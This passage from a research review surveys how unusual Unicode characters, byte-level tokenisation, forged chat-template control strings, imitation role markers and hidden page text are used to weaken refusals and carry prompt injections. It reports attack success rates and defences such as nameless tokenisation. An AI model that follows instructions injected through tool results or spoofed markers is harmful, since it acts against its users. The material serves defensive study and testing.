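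Look-alikes can mislead older classifiers too. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that they made a RoBERTa-based detector of AI-written text less reliable.

In the table below, "inside" means the character splits a word only if it is placed within the word and the tokeniser keeps it. "Not separately tested" means a study included the range but gave only a combined result for several kinds of character.

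| Range | Splits words? | Changed by NFKC? | Refusals and safety judgements | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Inside | Rarely | Wei and colleagues: ten judge models flagged fewer harmful replies | Altıntaş and colleagues: loss of 0.24 when emoji replaced words, 14 research models |
| Zero-width characters | Inside | No | Sarabamoun: 54.2% success on seven open models, no baseline | Altıntaş and colleagues: loss of 0.24 in Farsi and none in Chinese, 14 research models |
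| Direction controls | Inside | No | Sarabamoun: 52.8% success on seven open models, no baseline | Boucher and colleagues: worse translation and classification on systems from 2021 or earlier |
| Tag characters | Inside | No | Not separately tested | Graves: five commercial models sometimes followed hidden instructions |
| Variation selectors | Inside | No | Gao and colleagues: weaker refusals on four older open models | Zhuo and colleagues: lower mathematics scores on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models |
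| Combining marks | Often, by changing a letter | Sometimes, by joining the mark to its letter | Untested | Altıntaş and colleagues: loss of 0.60 with accented English, 14 research models |
| Look-alikes from other scripts | Often, by replacing a letter | No | Sarabamoun: 58.7% success on seven open models, no baseline | Altıntaş and colleagues: loss of 0.11, 14 research models |
| Full-width and mathematical letters | Usually, by replacing letters | Yes, into ordinary letters | Not separately tested | Altıntaş and colleagues: loss of 0.57 for full-width and 0.63 for double-struck letters, 14 research models |
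| Private-use characters | Inside | No | Not separately tested | Untested |

The numbers in different rows are hard to compare. Sarabamoun's percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded, while Altıntaş and colleagues' figures are relative losses in accuracy. The studies also altered different amounts of text. For example, full-width letters usually replace every letter of a passage, while a look-alike may replace only one. The loss from look-alikes could be smaller because they replaced fewer letters.

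### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use the same words and the same positions in them, and vary only the character. For each character, researchers could compare four versions of a request:

| | Nothing added | Character added |
|---|---|---|
| Key word whole | A: ordinary request | B: character beside the word |
| Key word split | C: ordinary text in the split tokens | D: character inside the word |

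Version C requires the researchers to feed tokens directly to the model, as Geh and colleagues did, and its split should match the one that the character causes in version D. If r stands for the refusal rate in each version, then:

- effect of splitting = r(A) − r(C)
- effect of the added character = r(A) − r(B)
- extra effect of the two together = r(B) + r(C) − r(A) − r(D)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests in version A, 86% in B, 72% in C and 60% in D. The character alone then lowers refusal by 4 points, and splitting alone lowers it by 18. Together they lower it by 30 points, 8 more than the sum of their separate effects.

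If the attacks work by breaking up words, C and D should have similar refusal rates for every character, and so should A and B. If learned associations matter more, refusal rates in B and D should vary between characters even when the splits are the same. The researchers would have to record the tokens in each case, because a character that merges with its neighbours, like the letter A in the mathematics test, splits the word differently from one that stays separate.

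The characters should include at least one from each range in the table, plus a space and a hyphen. The researchers should fix the positions in advance, since searching for the most damaging positions would give each character different ones. They should also apply the same changes to harmless requests, to identify models that refuse any strange-looking text. They should ask each model what the altered word means. People would need to check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions.

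Such a test needs many requests. If the model refuses about half of them in every version, a separate set of 200 requests for each version gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points for the difference between two rates. With 1,000 requests per version, the margin is about 4 points for that difference and 6 for the extra effect, which combines four rates. An extra effect of 8 points would then be just detectable. Using the same requests in all four versions should reduce these margins, because some of the variation between requests would cancel out.

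The choice of models matters as much as the choice of characters. To isolate the tokeniser's effect, researchers could give the same safety training to models like those in *TokSuite*, although one-billion-parameter models may be too weak to refuse reliably. To isolate the effect of what a model has learned, they could compare models that share a tokeniser but were trained on different data. They could test whether programs read the text differently by running the same requests with and without a filter and recording the text each program receives.

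The experiment should also include current commercial models, but services that accept only text would not allow version C, and some may delete or normalise characters before the model receives them.

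## Whether the weakness extends to other scripts and byte encodings

Most experiments so far altered English text, in which each letter takes one byte. In scripts whose letters take two or three bytes, a byte-level tokeniser can also split a letter across tokens.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

The three bytes of a Devanagari letter nearly always begin with E0 A4 or E0 A5. The pair E0 A4 is therefore very common in Hindi text, while each possible last byte is much rarer. Byte-level BPE ignores where characters end, so it merges E0 A4 into a token early on. Whether it also merges the last byte depends on how much Devanagari text the tokeniser was built from.

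Firestone and colleagues show how an OpenAI tokeniser splits अग्निमीळे ("I praise Agni"), from the opening of the *Rigveda*. It divides the nine code points, or 27 bytes, into twelve tokens, only two of which consist entirely of whole characters. The first letter, अ, becomes two tokens, E0 A4 and 85. The fifth token holds a complete sign followed by the first two bytes of the letter न, and the sixth holds that letter's last byte.

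Splitting characters seems to do little harm in ordinary text. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained 1.27-billion-parameter models that differed only in their tokenisers, and measured how often each tokeniser split a multi-byte character across several tokens. Meister scored how well the models predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. Across 29 tokenisers and 31 languages, a split rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a score 0.014 bits per byte worse, about 1% of a typical score. Cutting words into more tokens was associated with a similar loss (0.018), so the split characters may not be the cause.

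### Improbable pairs

An incomplete token such as E0 A4 needs an adjacent token to complete its character. Hindi text repeatedly pairs E0 A4 with the same few dozen final bytes, so a model can learn what each combination means. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, tested how models handle two incomplete tokens that complete each other but probably never appeared together in training.

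In one example, the first token holds the first two bytes of a Devanagari letter, and the second holds that letter's last byte and a whole Chinese character. The second token presumably exists because a common word in the tokeniser's training text had the same byte just before that Chinese character. Together, the two tokens form valid text that displays as two normal characters.

Jang and colleagues made harmless, meaningless phrases of this kind for five models from 2024, whose token lists each contained between 1,222 and 2,956 incomplete tokens. They paired tokens whose bytes together formed valid text, checked that the tokeniser produced that pair from the text, and kept pairs that mixed two scripts. They also excluded the less well trained half of each token list, so under-trained tokens are unlikely to explain the results. This gave 71 phrases for Mistral-Nemo and 100 for each of the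 other models. For comparison, they matched each phrase with a pair of complete tokens that were about equally well trained.

Jang and colleagues asked each model to repeat the phrase, explain its meaning, say whether it knew the phrase, and give the output of a short Python program that printed it. All four requests should have made the model reproduce the phrase, and the researchers counted a failure only if it got the phrase wrong every time.

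They then repeated the test with the same phrases split at character boundaries, so that no token held only part of a character. The table shows the share of phrases that each model failed to reproduce.

| Model | Pairs of complete tokens | Improbable pairs | Same phrases, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
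| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command-R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

The last two columns use the same characters, so an odd mixture of scripts cannot explain the difference between them. The tokens must have caused most of the failures on Llama, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, and about a third on Exaone. The control was also demanding, because the new split had more tokens to reproduce and was one the tokeniser never makes.

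This result complicates the view that breaking text into unusual tokens causes the damage. The tokeniser's usual split failed and an unusual one worked, as in Tang and colleagues' repairs of badly learned tokens. The result fits better with the view that the effect depends on what the model has learned, if that includes combinations of tokens as well as single characters.

The control does not prove that all incomplete tokens are fragile, because Jang and colleagues did not test common pairs, such as E0 A4 and 85. The effect they measured could come from the incomplete tokens or from the rarity of the combinations. Meister found small losses on ordinary text, which suggests that rarity matters a good deal.

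Command-R is an unexplained exception. All its phrases contained Hebrew letters, and 81 of the 100 combined Hebrew with Korean. To test whether the scripts were the reason, Jang and colleagues tried 38 Hebrew and Korean phrases on Llama 3.1. Cutting between characters reduced the failures from 32 to 20, which suggests the scripts were not the reason. However, Llama had no Hebrew tokens in the better-trained half of its list, so these phrases were not quite comparable with the others. Command-R's token list is about twice as long as most of the others, which may have affected how well it learned each token.

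Jang and colleagues did not test whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a different problem from failing to repeat a phrase. The more direct risk is that a model may corrupt a variable name or database entry that it cannot reproduce. The phrases that models fail to repeat also differ between tokenisers, so they could reveal which model an anonymous service uses.

### Why a model can write broken text

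Incomplete tokens affect a model's output as well as its input. Firestone and colleagues proved that any token list containing ill-formed bytes can produce ill-formed text. A string of bytes is well-formed if it divides exactly into whole UTF-8 characters. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a token list contains an ill-formed token, but that every sequence of tokens from the list is well-formed.
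2. A sequence can have any length, so the ill-formed token on its own is a sequence.
3. That sequence would have to be both well-formed and ill-formed, which is impossible.

The theorem covers both byte-level tokenisers and those with byte fallback, because both have tokens for single bytes such as E0, which is not a character by itself. A tokeniser avoids the problem only if every token consists of whole characters, since joining whole characters always gives well-formed text.

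The proof shows what can happen, but not how often. A well-trained model will nearly always follow E0 A4 with a suitable last byte, but the token list does not guarantee this. A reply can also reach its length limit halfway through a character.

### Decoding tokens one at a time

Even when a model's whole reply is well-formed, software can damage it by decoding the tokens separately. Most programs replace bytes they cannot decode with the replacement character, �. For the first letter of the *Rigveda*:

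- decode(E0 A4) followed by decode(85) gives ��
- decode(E0 A4 85) gives अ

The two results differ whenever a token boundary falls inside a character. Firestone and colleagues also split the longer example after its fifth token, which ends partway through न. Neither part contained the whole letter, so joining the decoded parts could not restore it.

Chat services often show a reply as the model writes it, and several programs for running models decoded characters before all their bytes had arrived. In 2023 a user of Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference reported missing and garbled characters in replies shown this way. Three similar programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, had the same fault. The usual fix is to hold back the bytes of an unfinished character until the rest arrive, but this does not help if the model never finishes the character.

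Similar faults affected programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar, for example to produce valid code. SynCode and Synchromesh checked the output character by character, so they had trouble with symbols such as ∀, which a tokeniser may split into two tokens, one for the bytes E2 88 and one for the byte 80. Neither token is a complete character, but the program has to allow the second after the first. When Firestone and colleagues asked a model to reply to each of 100 tweets with a single emoji, the old version of SynCode crashed every time. A new version that checked bytes never crashed, and the model chose the right emoji 62% of the time.

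These faults were ordinary bugs rather than attacks, but they fit the view that problems arise when programs read the same text differently. They can also affect security, because a program that silently drops ill-formed bytes joins the text on either side, which can change its meaning.

### Scripts that the tokeniser has rarely seen

A script that was rare in the tokeniser's training text may have no byte pairs frequent enough to be merged, so every letter stays split into separate bytes.

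Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, compares two tokenisers on a short sentence in Odia, the main language of the Indian state of Odisha. Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser has about 131,000 tokens but none for Odia letters, so it uses three tokens for each of the sentence's 31 letters and signs. The five spaces and the full stop take one token each, which brings the total to 99. Shravan's tokeniser is the same size but includes 725 tokens for Odia, and it needs only 21.

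Shravan also counted the average number of tokens per word in the same 2,009 sentences in each language:

| Tokeniser | English | Hindi | Tamil | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 4.83 |
| gpt-oss | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 6.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.23 | 2.95 | 4.92 | 7.61 |
| Qwen3 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 10.00 | 13.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 12.28 | 16.78 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 18.18 |

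The tokenisers produce almost equal token counts in English, but in Odia the highest count is nearly four times the lowest. Coverage of one Indian script is a poor guide to coverage of another. Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser handles Tamil much better than Llama's does, but is slightly worse at Odia.

These counts do not show whether a model is easier to mislead in Odia. On the word-breaking view, an inserted character should do little further harm to a word already split into single bytes, because the word has no merges left to break. Ghosh and Jyothi's results suggest the opposite, since unusual segmentation tended to do more harm in languages that the tokeniser already cut into many pieces.

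Single bytes are not always a disadvantage. Meister also tested the models on 215 languages, 184 of which were missing from the training data. In this test, models whose tokenisers used more tokens per word tended to predict text better, with a correlation of −0.57 between tokens per word and bits per byte. Meister suggests that a model makes cautious predictions when it reads an unknown language in short byte tokens, but confident wrong ones when it reads longer tokens that it learned from other languages. When Meister counted the tokens on different text, the correlation weakened to −0.37 and was no longer statistically significant.

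### Korean syllables

Some changes are possible only in particular scripts. Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. The syllable 한 can be a single code point, stored as the three bytes ED 95 9C, or three separate jamo, which take nine bytes. The two forms normally look the same on screen. NFC, the form of normalisation that joins letters and accents, also joins these jamo into the single code point.

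Whether a model receives the same tokens for both versions therefore depends on its tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues compared 14 tokenisers. Four of them, including Qwen 3's, normalise text in a way that makes the two versions identical. The paper lists the other ten, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, as applying no normalisation.

The closest available measurement is of visible typing errors. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) added errors to 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions at five rates, from 5% to 25% of the syllables (or of the spaces, when they deleted spaces). The table gives the average accuracy across the five rates for two of their four main models.

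| Error | Effect on the text | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| Deleted spaces | Words run together | 46.9% | 50.4% |
| Repeated letter | Whole syllable with a loose letter after it | 45.3% | 49.2% |
| Wrong neighbouring key | Often a different syllable | 43.7% | 46.8% |
| Dropped final consonant | A different syllable | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| Swapped letters | Syllable broken into loose letters | 41.4% | 46.4% |

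At the highest error rate, EXAONE lost up to 10 percentage points and Qwen up to 7. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the much larger Qwen3-235B also lost more from errors within syllables than from deleted spaces.

Adding a loose letter beside a whole syllable did less harm than breaking the syllable up. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for characters beside and inside English words. But dropping a final consonant, which leaves a normal-looking syllable, hurt Qwen about as much as swapping letters did, so much of the damage could come from the wrong word rather than from unusual tokens. Testing decomposed syllables would avoid this ambiguity, because they keep every letter in its place.

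### Arabic vowel marks and Chinese components

Arabic and Farsi writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels. Adding them keeps the text readable for people but puts it in a form that a model has seen less often. Altıntaş and colleagues included such marks in a test of accents and other optional marks outside English. Their 14 research models lost an average of 44% of their accuracy, with a range of 33% to 55%. The category also appears to include wrong accents in Italian, so the figure does not apply to Arabic script alone. ByT5, which reads single bytes, lost exactly the average, so here too the loss does not depend on breaking up longer tokens.

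The same models lost 0.31 on average from unusual ways of typing other languages, such as Turkish without its special letters or Chinese and Farsi in the Latin alphabet. They lost 0.21 from typing errors, faulty spacing, look-alike letters and similar noise in non-English text, compared with 0.15 in English.

An attacker can also alter Chinese text by replacing a character with a radical that looks just like it. Radicals are the traditional components of characters, and Unicode gives them separate code points. For example, the radical ⼈ (U+2F08) resembles 人 ("person", U+4EBA). NFKC replaces the radical with the ordinary character, but NFC leaves it unchanged.

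A writer can also split a character into its parts. The character 好 ("good") consists of 女 and 子, which form an ordinary word for "woman" when written separately. Splitting it gives the model familiar characters with a different meaning, whereas splitting an English word usually gives fragments that mean little. None of the figures above measures the effect of either change.

### UTF-16, Shift-JIS and GB18030

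Not all text arrives as UTF-8. Windows and JavaScript use UTF-16 internally, some older Japanese files use Shift-JIS, and GB18030 is a Chinese national standard. Each stores the character 中 ("middle") differently:

| Encoding | Bytes per character | Bytes for 中 |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 1 to 4 | E4 B8 AD |
| UTF-16 | 2 or 4 | 4E 2D |
| Shift-JIS | 1 or 2 | 92 86 |
| GB18030 | 1, 2 or 4 | D6 D0 |

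Software normally converts such text to Unicode code points or UTF-8 before the tokeniser runs. If the conversion is correct, the model receives the same tokens whichever encoding the file used. But a wrong conversion can change the characters without causing an error. Jang and colleagues tested valid Unicode text, as did Lee and Lee, so neither study's failure rates apply to wrongly converted text.

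A program can misread UTF-16 text by assuming the wrong byte order. Capital A is 00 41 in one order and 41 00 in the other, so a program that assumes the wrong one reads it as U+4100, a rare Chinese character. A program can also cut a character in half. Firestone and colleagues describe UTF-16 as using two bytes for every code point, but those above U+FFFF, including most emoji, take four. Cutting between the two halves leaves pieces that valid UTF-8 cannot represent, so a later program has to reject or replace them.

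Shift-JIS has a different problem, because the second byte of a Japanese character can have the same value as an ASCII character. For example, 表 ("table") is 95 5C, and 5C is a backslash in ASCII. Many programming languages give the backslash a special meaning, so a program that searches the raw bytes may treat half of a Japanese character as an instruction, which cannot happen in UTF-8.

Decoding UTF-8 text as GB18030 can produce different but valid characters. The greeting 你好 ("hello") is E4 BD A0 E5 A5 BD in UTF-8. A program that decodes these six bytes as GB18030 splits them into three pairs and produces 浣犲ソ, two unrelated Chinese characters and a Japanese letter. Because all three are valid characters, the program reports no error, and the tokeniser receives nothing to indicate that the message was a greeting.

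## Whether the weakness extends to markup and control tokens

Markup is text that specifies how software should treat other text. Its three kinds affect language models in different ways, and only the first always does so through tokenisation.

| Kind of markup | Example | What the model receives | Tokenisation problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that stand for control tokens | The marker that opens a user's turn in a chat | One control token | Yes |
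| Markup read as ordinary characters | Asterisks around a word in Markdown, a command in LaTeX | Ordinary tokens | Only if it splits a word or imitates a control token |
| Markup that decides what a page displays | HTML that makes text white on a white background | The hidden text, sometimes with its markup | No |

One piece of HTML can belong to both of the last two kinds. For example, a bold tag in the middle of a word changes how the word looks on the page and also splits the word if the model reads the page's source.

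### How a chat becomes one string

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages with a chat template, a fixed pattern that puts markers around each one. If a user asks about a web page, the sequence might start with a marker that opens a turn, the word "system", the developer's instructions and a marker that closes the turn. The user's question comes next, between its own markers, followed by the text of the page, which the template labels as tool output.

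Each marker is a control token with its own number and a written form, called here its control string. The tokeniser usually processes the template and the messages together, and it converts any control string it finds into the corresponding control token. If a web page contains the strings that close a tool's output and open a user's turn, the model receives the same numbers as if the user had sent a new message.

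This can make prompt injection more effective. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Anyone can look up the control strings for open models.

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested the tokenisers of 256 text-generation models, and all of them converted a control string inside a user's message into the control token. The models were those among the 400 most downloaded on a public site that had a chat template, had control tokens and loaded without running the developer's own code.

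Hugging Face's software has a setting that splits control strings into ordinary tokens. With it switched on, 56.6% of the tokenisers still produced at least one control token from a message. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has marked as "special", and many developers do not mark those for tool calls, tool results and written reasoning. The gap affected 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenisers but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

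This fits the view that the weakness comes from programs parsing the same text differently. The program that fetched the page treats the string as part of the page, while the tokeniser treats it as part of the chat's structure.

### Nameless tokenisation

Yang and colleagues propose a way to keep control tokens out of reach of any text. Let C be the set of control tokens that a template uses, and E(t) the set of tokens that the tokeniser produces from a message t. Messages cannot forge control tokens if

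E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every possible t,

which means that the two sets never have a token in common. An ordinary tokeniser fails this condition when t is simply a control string.

Most tokenisers look up control strings in a separate table before they start cutting up the rest of the text. The new method, which the researchers call *nameless tokenisation*, uses this in three steps:

1. Copy the tokeniser and empty the copy's table. The copy has the same ordinary tokens and merges, but no text can make it produce a control token.
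2. Fill in the chat template with placeholders instead of messages, and find the control strings that the template itself contains.
3. Write the control tokens for those strings directly, and pass everything else, including the messages, through the copy.

The control tokens keep their numbers and their meaning for the model, but they no longer have a written name for a message to use. A control string in a message reaches the model whole, as a series of ordinary tokens. On test prompts without an attack, the method always produced the same tokens as the standard method.

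### Variations of control strings

The researchers then tested 16,415 variations of control strings. These included changes of case, added spaces and zero-width characters, full-width letters, and Unicode's four normalisation forms.

| Tokeniser | Variations that produced a control token |
|---|---|
| Standard | 27.3% |
| Standard, with the existing setting | 5.1% |
| Nameless | 0% |

With the existing setting, the rate reached 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. Filters that search for the control strings also blocked every variation, but they alter the message.

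A control string written in full-width characters has different code points from the original, so a simple lookup would miss it. If a program applies NFKC normalisation before the lookup, however, the full-width characters become ordinary ones and the string matches. Whether unusual characters can forge a control token therefore depends on whether the software normalises text before looking for control strings.

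Yang and colleagues' 27.3% is a single total for all kinds of variation, so it does not measure how often unusual characters succeed. Normalisation leaves plain ASCII text unchanged, so some variations of an ASCII control string may have been identical to the original. The zero for the new method is more informative because it follows from the design and would hold for any other set of variations.

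### Attacks on five models

Yang and colleagues tested how much forged control tokens matter by giving five open models 296 short tasks. The tasks were judging the sentiment of a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. They added an instruction to the text telling the model to reply with a fixed code instead. The attack success rate is the share of replies that contained the code.

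The researchers introduced the same instruction in five ways: with no markers, after misspelled markers, and after genuine control strings that imitated a new user message, a system message or a tool result. They compared nameless tokenisation with three filters that delete control strings, replace them with a placeholder, or rewrite them in full-width characters.

| Introduced by | No defence | Deleted | Placeholder | Full-width | Nameless |
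|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

Nameless tokenisation worked best against forged tool results. However, only two of the models have a template for tool results, and nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B (66.2% to 14.5%). Deleting the strings worked better against forged user messages because it also removed the text that looked like a marker.

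Every defence made forged system messages more successful on average, and nameless tokenisation raised their success the most. Without the control tokens, the forged system message stays inside the user's turn, and some models followed it more often there. On Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 25.7% to 90.9%.

The filters also damage text that legitimately contains control strings, such as a programmer's log. The researchers wrote 200 tasks in which the model had to copy such text or find, count or redact the markers. Models got 59.9% right with nameless tokenisation, 8.5% with the standard method and between 2.2% and 24.1% with the filters.

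### The control token and the visible wording

A forged message could mislead a model through its control tokens or through wording that looks like a new message. Nameless tokenisation separates these two causes because it removes the control tokens but keeps the wording.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a system message warning that the user's text was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. Each cell below gives three success rates, in this order: for the instruction with no markers, for the instruction after a forged user message in ordinary tokens, and for the instruction after the same forged message with real control tokens.

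| Model | Usual system message | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8 → 99.0 → 99.7% | 0.0 → 2.4 → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 → 99.7 → 100% | 3.7 → 50.0 → 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0 → 67.2 → 100% | 0.0 → 23.3 → 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 → 98.0 → 100% | 65.2 → 41.2 → 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0 → 100 → 100% | 99.3 → 100 → 98.3% |
| Average | 62.4 → 92.8 → 99.9% | 33.6 → 43.4 → 69.9% |

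With the usual system message, the wording raised the rate at which models obeyed by 30.4 percentage points on average, and the control tokens raised it by only 7.1. But four of the models already obeyed at least 98% of the time when the markers were ordinary text, so the control tokens could add at most 2 points for each of them. Nearly all of the 7.1 points came from Ministral, the only model whose rate could rise by more than that.

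With the warning, the wording added about 10 points and the control tokens added about 27. Llama and Ministral almost never followed a plain instruction but nearly always followed one placed after real control tokens. The warning had no useful effect on GPT-OSS, with or without markers.

How much control tokens matter therefore depends on how well the model resists injections without them. The tasks were simple and the code the models had to produce was harmless, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to risk in a real product.

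### The same text with and without control tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that control tokens had a much larger effect in a test with tools. A model read a tool result containing an instruction to call a different tool, and the attack succeeded if the model called that tool. The forged text closed the tool result, opened a system message with the instruction and then started a new user message.

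Splitting the control strings into ordinary tokens makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and the extra length alone might affect the model. The researchers therefore compared this version with one that had the same text and number of tokens but kept the control tokens and split some ordinary words instead. The table shows the results for 400 cases in which the injected instruction would cause direct harm.

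| Model | Control tokens kept | Control strings split | Difference | Plain labels instead of markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8 points | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58 points | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60 points | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 59 points | 31.1% |

In a second set of 400 cases about stealing data, the difference was 39 to 66 points on the last three models and close to zero on Qwen3-8B. Splitting ordinary words never changed the success rate by more than 1.7 points, so the extra tokens do not explain the results.

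Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Control tokens raised how often the model obeyed by 0.3 points in Yang and colleagues' first test, by 48 points in their test with the warning, and by 50 to 58 points in Zhan and colleagues' tests. The first increase is so small because the model almost always obeyed without them.

Qwen3-8B differs because it can infer from the wording that a new message seems to have begun. When Zhan and colleagues stopped it from reasoning in writing before it answered, the attack's success rate with split control strings fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the difference grew from 8 to 50 points. Written reasoning helped the attacker here, but it made the related Qwen3-4B more likely to refuse harmful requests with broken-up words.

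Breaking up the name of something dangerous can weaken a model's refusal, but breaking up a control string usually weakens the attack. The view that unusual characters do harm by breaking up words therefore does not apply to control strings.

A better explanation is that a model can learn to treat control tokens as reliable signs of a new speaker, because during training they appear only where a real message begins or ends. In three pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions preferred the control token more strongly than the untuned version did.

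Zhan and colleagues also changed only the embedding (the token's row of numbers) at each marker in Llama-3.1-8B. The attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original embedding and 96.1% with another control token's embedding, but only 58.4% with the average embedding of the split pieces. The embedding of a similar ordinary token worked as well as the original (98.4%), so the effect comes from the learned numbers, not the token's reserved status.

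The effect carried over to AgentDojo, which tests models on longer tasks that take several steps with tools. Control tokens added 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B, slightly more than in the direct-harm cases. They added 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B, compared with 18 in the direct-harm cases.

Splitting control strings does not stop an attacker who adapts. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the success rate of adapted attacks came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the rate without the defence.

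### Imitation markers and commercial models

Companies that offer models online can prevent messages from producing control tokens, but a message's wording may still mislead the model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put imitation markers and a fake user request into tool results on AgentDojo. They compared how often models carried out the fake request with how often models carried out the same request when it came from the user.

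| Model | Request from the user | Same request in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models treated the fake request almost exactly like a real one. In a simpler test with everyday tasks such as managing a calendar, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). Edelman and colleagues let the injected text through unchanged, so a product that filters tool results might be less vulnerable.

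These attacks imitated both the markers and the way users write. To test the two separately, the researchers asked models whether a given passage came from a tool. Some tool results contained text written like a user's message, with no markers, and others contained random web text inside imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the user-style text but failed on the text with imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on the user-style text.

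An attack can work through style alone. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) inserted fake reasoning that imitated the model's own style into users' messages. Rewriting the same argument in a different style cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. No tokeniser setting could prevent this attack, because the fake reasoning needs no control token.

### Markup inside words

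Markdown, HTML and LaTeX usually reach a model as ordinary characters, and they can split a word just as an emoji can. In the toy word "steam", making the s bold in Markdown puts asterisks between "s" and "team", which blocks the last merge, although the rendered page still shows a whole word. LaTeX can write the é in "café" as a backslash and an apostrophe followed by a plain e, so a model given the source receives different tokens from one given the finished document.

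Terminal codes work in a similar way. They start with an invisible ASCII control character and can change the text colour, move the cursor or erase what is on the line in a terminal, the text window where programmers run commands. A person sees the result, but a model reading a saved log may receive the codes themselves, along with any erased text. This resembles the backspace attacks in *Bad Characters*.

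There is little evidence on how much any of this affects refusals. The refusal experiments described so far did not test LaTeX or terminal codes. For Markdown, the nearest result is from Zhuo and colleagues, who found that putting asterisks after every character made a model much worse at school mathematics. That changes the text far more than bolding a letter does.

HTML also has character entities, which are codes that stand for characters. The é in "café" can be written as `&eacute;`, and a browser shows the same word either way. If the program that prepares the page decodes the entity, the tokeniser receives é. Otherwise it receives the eight characters of the code.

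The closest test of entities concerns markers rather than ordinary words. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, a program that many developers use to fill in prompts. By default, Handlebars replaces some characters, including angle brackets, ampersands and quotation marks, with entities to protect web pages from malicious code. It leaves square brackets, colons and the hash signs of Markdown headings unchanged.

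Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models, using seven ways of introducing an injected instruction. The effect is easiest to see on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. These are its success rates when the instruction told it to abandon its task:

| Style of marker | Markers that stayed intact | Without entities | With entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | None | 94% | 75% |
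| ChatML, an OpenAI format | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | A third | 33% | 0% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| Names followed by a colon | All | 100% | 100% |
| No markers | – | 88% | 90% |

Entities lowered the success rate only where they changed the markers. The same was true of the other models, but the differences were small for GPT-4.1 mini, which followed 96% of the instructions without entities and 94% with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed almost none in either case. Each figure in the table comes from 16 scenarios, each run three times, so small differences mean little.

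Rashidi sent each prompt to the model as a single user message, in which the markers were ordinary text. The entities changed both the tokens and the appearance of the markers, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

Nobody seems to have tested entities as a way of changing how ordinary words are split. The encodings Sarabamoun tested did not include them. If the word-breaking view is right, an entity inside a key word should weaken refusal about as much as a space in the same place. A test would have to record whether any program decoded the entity before the text reached the model, because in that case the model would receive the ordinary word.

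### Text that a page hides

Display markup can hide a whole instruction without changing any of its characters. The text a person sees then differs from the text the model receives, as with invisible characters, but the instruction's words can keep their usual tokens.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) make a similar distinction when classifying prompt injections in *SoK*. They separate *construction*, how the injected text is written, from *delivery*, how it reaches the model.

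| Form | Classified as |
|---|---|
| Imitation control tokens and role labels | Construction: imitates a trusted source |
| Invisible Unicode characters that reach the model | Construction: obscures the text |
| Instructions written as code or data | Construction: obscures the text |
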